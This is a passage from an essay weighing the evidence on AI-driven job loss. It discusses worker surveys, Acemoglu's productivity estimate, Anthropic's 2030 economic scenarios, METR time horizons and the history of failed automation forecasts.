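Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, asked workers instead of employers. He commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2026. YouGov asked them whether they had lost a job since 2023 "due to AI, such as AI's automation of your previous job's tasks". Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports that about 3% said yes and 95% said no. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion related to AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost jobs to AI.

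SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) calculates that three per cent is about 4.9 million workers, or between 3.4 and 6.5 million after allowing for sampling error. That is more than 25 times the number of cuts that employers had blamed on AI by the end of July. Small firms' unannounced layoffs could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

The 3% is only about 38 people. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake, a third of those answers would be wrong. People also rarely know the real reason they were dismissed, and a worker whose employer cut jobs to pay for AI could reasonably answer yes. But the survey included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and not found another. Freelancers who lost clients might not have thought of that as losing a job.

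Results from other surveys depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 employed adults in February 2026, 1% of those who had been through a layoff named AI or automation as the main reason. In a July survey of 1,000 laid-off workers by the website ResumeGenius, 53% believed that AI or automation had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. Gallup's sample is far better, but its question would miss layoffs in which AI was a secondary reason.

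Workers are more worried about the future than these reports of past losses would justify. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. That is nearly seven times the share in Dixon's survey who said this had happened to them over a longer period.

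### What announcements can show

A layoff announcement would be good evidence that AI had replaced workers if the company named the tasks AI had taken over and showed that output and quality held up for several months after the staff left. Commonwealth Bank's claim about its call centre failed a much easier test within weeks.

Most announcements are less specific, but people who lose their jobs are no better off if their employer only expected AI to do their work. Workers who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer than others to find a new one, and those aged 35 and over are affected most, according to Goldman research described in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

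Layoffs made in expectation of AI are therefore real job losses, but they are evidence of what managers believe about AI rather than of what it can do now. They bear mainly on premise 4, since a manager who cuts jobs before the software arrives evidently intends to use it to replace labour rather than raise output. Tests and workplace studies remain much better evidence on premises 1 and 2, that AI can do the work and that it does so reliably inside firms.

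## Do forecasts of mass job loss rest on what AI can do now?

A manager who cuts jobs because AI might soon do the work is making a forecast. Economists make forecasts too, but they usually publish their inputs, so readers can check which inputs come from data on current AI systems and which are guesses about the next few years.

### Acemoglu's small estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, whose task model with Restrepo describes how automation affects wages. In 2024 he used Hulten's theorem to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Under this theorem, a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP.

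Acemoglu took about 20% of American work tasks to be exposed to AI, and assumed that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years. Early chatbot trials suggested a saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving was about 14.4%:

20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is less than 0.07% a year. Economists at Goldman Sachs expected annual productivity growth to be about 1.5 percentage points higher for a decade, roughly twenty times as much, according to the website Price of Thinking. Some of the difference arises because Goldman forecast output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

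Acemoglu's inputs imply a rough limit on job losses, though his result is not a forecast of jobs. AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks (20% × 23%) in ten years. Even if it did all of them without help and output did not grow, only about a twentieth of the work would disappear.

All three inputs are dated. The exposure figure comes from the 2023 ratings, which predate agents. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, and AI has become cheaper since. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the average price businesses paid for a given amount of AI text fell 41% between March and late summer 2026. The cost saving comes from trials of assistants, not agents.

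With updated inputs of 30% of tasks exposed, half of those profitable and a saving of 25%, the gain is about 3.75% over ten years. That is nearly six times Acemoglu's figure but still under 0.4% a year. A gain of 15% would take roughly 50% exposed, 75% profitable and a saving of 40%. None of those three numbers matches what firms got from AI in 2026.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026) models the US economy up to the start of 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues, including McCrory, wrote it for Anthropic. The model divides workers into "cognitive occupations" (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else. The cognitive group holds 62% of workers and includes nurses and teachers, so it is broader than most definitions of white-collar work.

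The table lists the main assumptions. In the paper's survey of the public, normal conditions meant a three-month job search, and the last row uses the same conversion.

| Assumption | Recent data | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: share of all tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
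| Autonomy: share of that work AI does alone | About 50% in chat, 75% through the API | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| New tasks for people per 100 that AI automates | About 50 (1987–2017) | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Adjustment: months to find work in a new occupation | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 |

The model turns these assumptions into the following results.

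| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

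Unemployment reaches Amodei's range of 10–20% only in the extreme scenario, a few months before his deadline. The model does not separate junior staff from senior, so it can't be used to test his claim about entry-level jobs.

All three scenarios start from the same capability and adoption figures for mid-2026. Multiplying the two gives the share of the economy's work for which people used AI, about 1.4%. By 2030 that share is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI use grows about 21-fold in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues label the 2030 values as assumptions and attach no probabilities to them.

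The extreme scenario's 50% capability figure is less speculative than some of its other assumptions. Under the 2023 ratings, 46% of the average occupation's tasks were already exposed if tool-dependent tasks counted in full. The larger leaps are the assumptions that AI does 90% of its share alone, more than doubles productivity there, and creates no new tasks for people.

The model can also give a rough estimate of what present AI could do if more firms adopted it. If capability stayed at 14% and adoption rose to 60%, AI would be involved in 8.4% of the economy's work, less than in the substantial scenario. But the 14% is observed exposure, which counts only what people already use Claude for. Using the 30% average from the 2023 ratings instead gives 18%, more than in the substantial scenario. Wider adoption of existing systems could change office work considerably, but on these numbers it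 would not produce the extreme scenario.

According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably require fast adoption and AI that improves itself, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The model calculates what such a technology would do to jobs, but does not show that it is coming. Korinek and colleagues say that the gains from self-improvement are in effect "hard-coded" into the productivity assumption.

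Some economists who reviewed an early draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Some questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, since that depends on how much more customers buy as prices fall. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

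The model's treatment of unemployment has gaps too. In the model, a laid-off programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which understates the cost of switching. The model also leaves out the further job losses that would follow if many people lost their pay and spent less. And it assumes that pay in cognitive jobs adjusts fairly quickly, each year closing half of the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed. If employers were slower to cut pay, they would cut more jobs.

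### Why Moll and Imas doubt explosive growth

The extreme scenario combines mass unemployment with growth of 15% a year, and the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think growth of that kind is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that it requires all of the following:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
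- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, instead of shifting their money to things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

They also suggest thinking about levels of wealth before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be remarkable. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30.

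Moll and Andrew Ho have bet three people that US real GDP per person won't grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033 (Marginal Revolution, *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Moll and Ho staked $240,000, and the other side staked $60,000. At those odds, betting on explosive growth makes sense for anyone who thinks its probability is above 20%, so taking that side doesn't require believing it is likely.

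Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, think that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, and suggest growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline. That is close to the 5.4% growth in the substantial scenario for the year to 2030, and unemployment in that scenario stays below 5%.

Their argument is weaker against job losses than against growth, because office workers could lose their jobs even if growth is slow. If the second condition fails because people spend more on things that need human workers, displaced staff can find work there. But if the third fails because nobody can afford the extra output, growth disappoints and unemployment gets worse. Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" automation would also displace workers without producing much growth.

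### METR's time horizons

People who expect the extreme outcome often point to a chart from METR, which also ran the trials with software developers. METR records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then tests AI models on the same tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of four hours means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for four hours.

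*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the newest values, from METR's November 2026 update. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have reached a horizon of about one working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would pass a 2,000-hour working year after 5.6 more doublings, or about 20 months, in mid-2028. Extrapolations like this make large job losses by 2030 seem plausible.

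Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't always reflect equal progress in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, which gives some support to using the chart for longer tasks.

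The test also has few long tasks. In its January 2026 version, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). The November version added much longer tasks, but their difficulty ratings depend on estimates of how long people would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's post on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult.

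The update also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because software can check each answer. Training a model to choose research directions is much harder, because nobody may know for months whether a choice was good.

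### What the trends would have to show

For the time horizon to imply that AI can take over whole jobs, the success rate would have to be far above 50%. If AI gets a week's work right only half the time, a firm still has to find out which results are correct, and the horizon at a 95% success rate is necessarily shorter. Progress on software tasks that can be checked automatically would also have to carry over to work that can't.

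For time horizons to predict the loss of office jobs, the length of tasks would have to be what makes them hard for AI. The Remote Labor Index showed no such pattern, so the Center for AI Safety chose not to use time horizons there. Most of an accounts payable clerk's tasks take minutes, and a model with a one-week horizon is already far beyond them by this measure. The clerk more likely stays employed because the work requires access to old software, facts that nobody wrote down, and answers from colleagues. A longer horizon helps a model with those only indirectly.

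The Remote Labor Index is the better trend to extrapolate, because it counts work that a client would accept. Its best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, although better test conditions explain some of that. The forecast depends heavily on the curve drawn through these two points. A straight line reaches 50% in mid-2028 and 90% in September 2030. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near 100%, reaches 50% in early 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. A share that starts near zero more often follows an S-shape, but two points are too few to confirm it. Most of the projects are visual or audio work, so neither curve applies to clerks or analysts.

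Both trends could also speed up if AI contributes to its own development. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The near-doubling in the pace of benchmark gains is some evidence for the self-improvement that the extreme scenario needs, but it is far from showing that such self-improvement will occur.

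### Amodei's case for acting early

Amodei accepts that mass job loss has not happened yet, but he argues that governments should prepare now because they need years to set up wage insurance or change the tax system. If firms cut staff almost at once, as he expects, a government that waited for unemployment to rise would be too late to help the first few million people.

Imas's example of the firm that saves a salary only when it automates the last task in a job lends this some support.

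Anthropic's policy proposal also guards against a wrong forecast by dividing its measures into tiers according to how much disruption has occurred. The most expensive measures apply only if the link between work and income breaks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that very fast growth would bring in enough tax revenue to help displaced workers. But if growth were slow and job losses large, as in so-so automation, that revenue would not be available.

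People can prepare for a bad outcome without believing it is the most likely one. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is about 8 points above normal, or nearly 14 million more people out of work. Someone who gave that scenario a one-in-ten chance would have good reason to fix unemployment insurance first, but not to tell students that junior office jobs are about to disappear.

### Slow technologies and failed forecasts

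The sceptics' best evidence is how long earlier technologies took to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of mechanical power in the US until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Factories had to be redesigned around electric motors, much as firms now have to reorganise office work around AI agents.

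Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and co-author of the Anthropic scenarios, gives a more recent example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen nearly as much, and US growth has stayed near 2% a year. He attributes this to "weak links", slow steps that hold back everything that depends on them. He still thinks AI could well speed up growth, but more slowly than its abilities suggest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make the same argument using the history of automation in major American industries.

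AI needs less new equipment than electricity did, and a quarter of American firms were using it within four years of ChatGPT's release, so a 38-year delay is unlikely. The comparison with electricity is better evidence that firms take much longer to use a technology deeply than to start using it. According to Nolan, Clark also expects AI to improve very quickly but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

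Past forecasts of job loss give another reason for caution. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They had experts label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder had estimated that 22–29% of American jobs could move abroad. Nothing close to either share of jobs disappeared, and unemployment fell from about 7% in 2013 to 4% in November 2026.

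Frey, Osborne and Blinder described which jobs could go, but many readers took this as a forecast of which jobs would go, the same mistake as treating exposure as job loss. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation and accountants 94%. Telemarketing has since collapsed, mostly for reasons other than AI, while the United States has more accountants than it did then. The study also treated originality as protection against automation, but language models now write well. A bad record of predicting job losses therefore doesn't show that forecasts of AI's abilities will be too high.

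### What economists, forecasters and the public expect

Almost all economists who publish forecasts expect growth below 3% a year, while people who work in AI expect much more, up to 30%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Moll thinks AI insiders extrapolate from their own industry to others, as German industrialists did in 2022 when they predicted disaster if Russian gas stopped flowing.

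Debate has done little to bring forecasters closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median answer was 5% and the experts' was 25%. After the groups exchanged arguments, with rewards for understanding the other side, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a later study, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's case and did not converge either. Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are weak evidence, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. That seems right, since an economic model can produce explosive or ordinary growth depending on its inputs.

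These surveys asked about growth, which is only loosely tied to jobs. The labour economist Guy Berger addresses jobs directly in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger 2026). He is reasonably confident that AI will not cause unemployment as bad as in 2009–13 for longer than that period lasted. He expects rapid and unpleasant change in particular occupations, spread over years and probably decades. He also points out that software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year, although AI has changed their work more than almost anyone's. He advises readers not to trust confident predictions, including his own.

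Some people who expect smaller effects from AI are also concerned. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed a letter urging policymakers to prioritise research on AI's economic effects, which they thought could exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. Nolan reports that Acemoglu was among them.

The public's expectations are closer to the middle. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and put their answers into the model. The median answers produced results near the substantial scenario, with unemployment around 5%, and about 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario. These answers help show what people fear, but the respondents had no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

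### Which forecasts are projections

The table separates the evidence in each forecast from its assumptions about the future.

| Forecast | Evidence about AI at the time | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.66% productivity gain over ten years | 2023 exposure ratings and early chatbot trials | AI takes on few further tasks |
| Anthropic's modest scenario | Use of AI in 2025–26 | The share of work done with AI roughly triples by 2030 |
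| Anthropic's extreme scenario | The same starting point | That share rises 21-fold, and AI does nearly all of it alone |
| Amodei: 10–20% unemployment within five years | AI's skill at many junior office tasks | AI that can do nearly all mental work arrives soon, and firms adopt it quickly |

None of the forecasts of mass unemployment rests only on what AI can do now. They start from AI's skill at drafting, coding and analysis, but their large numbers come from assumptions about improvement, autonomy and adoption. Forecasts of small effects also rely on a projection. Acemoglu's holds only if the list of tasks AI can profitably do stays short for ten years, and progress since 2024 already makes that doubtful.

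A projection can still be the most reasonable forecast available. AI failed 97.5% of Remote Labor Index projects in October 2025 and 84% nine months later, so a forecast based only on what it could do in October would have been too low. Ignoring a trend like that is also an assumption, and usually a worse one. Projecting that AI's test scores will improve therefore has a good recent record.

Predicting mass unemployment from better test scores has no such record. So far, large gains on single tasks have mostly led to smaller gains in firms' output, so Amodei's forecast of job losses could be wrong even if he is right about the technology.

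Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads, and how much productivity rises where firms use it. The model's three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the calm employment figures of 2026 are compatible with all of them.
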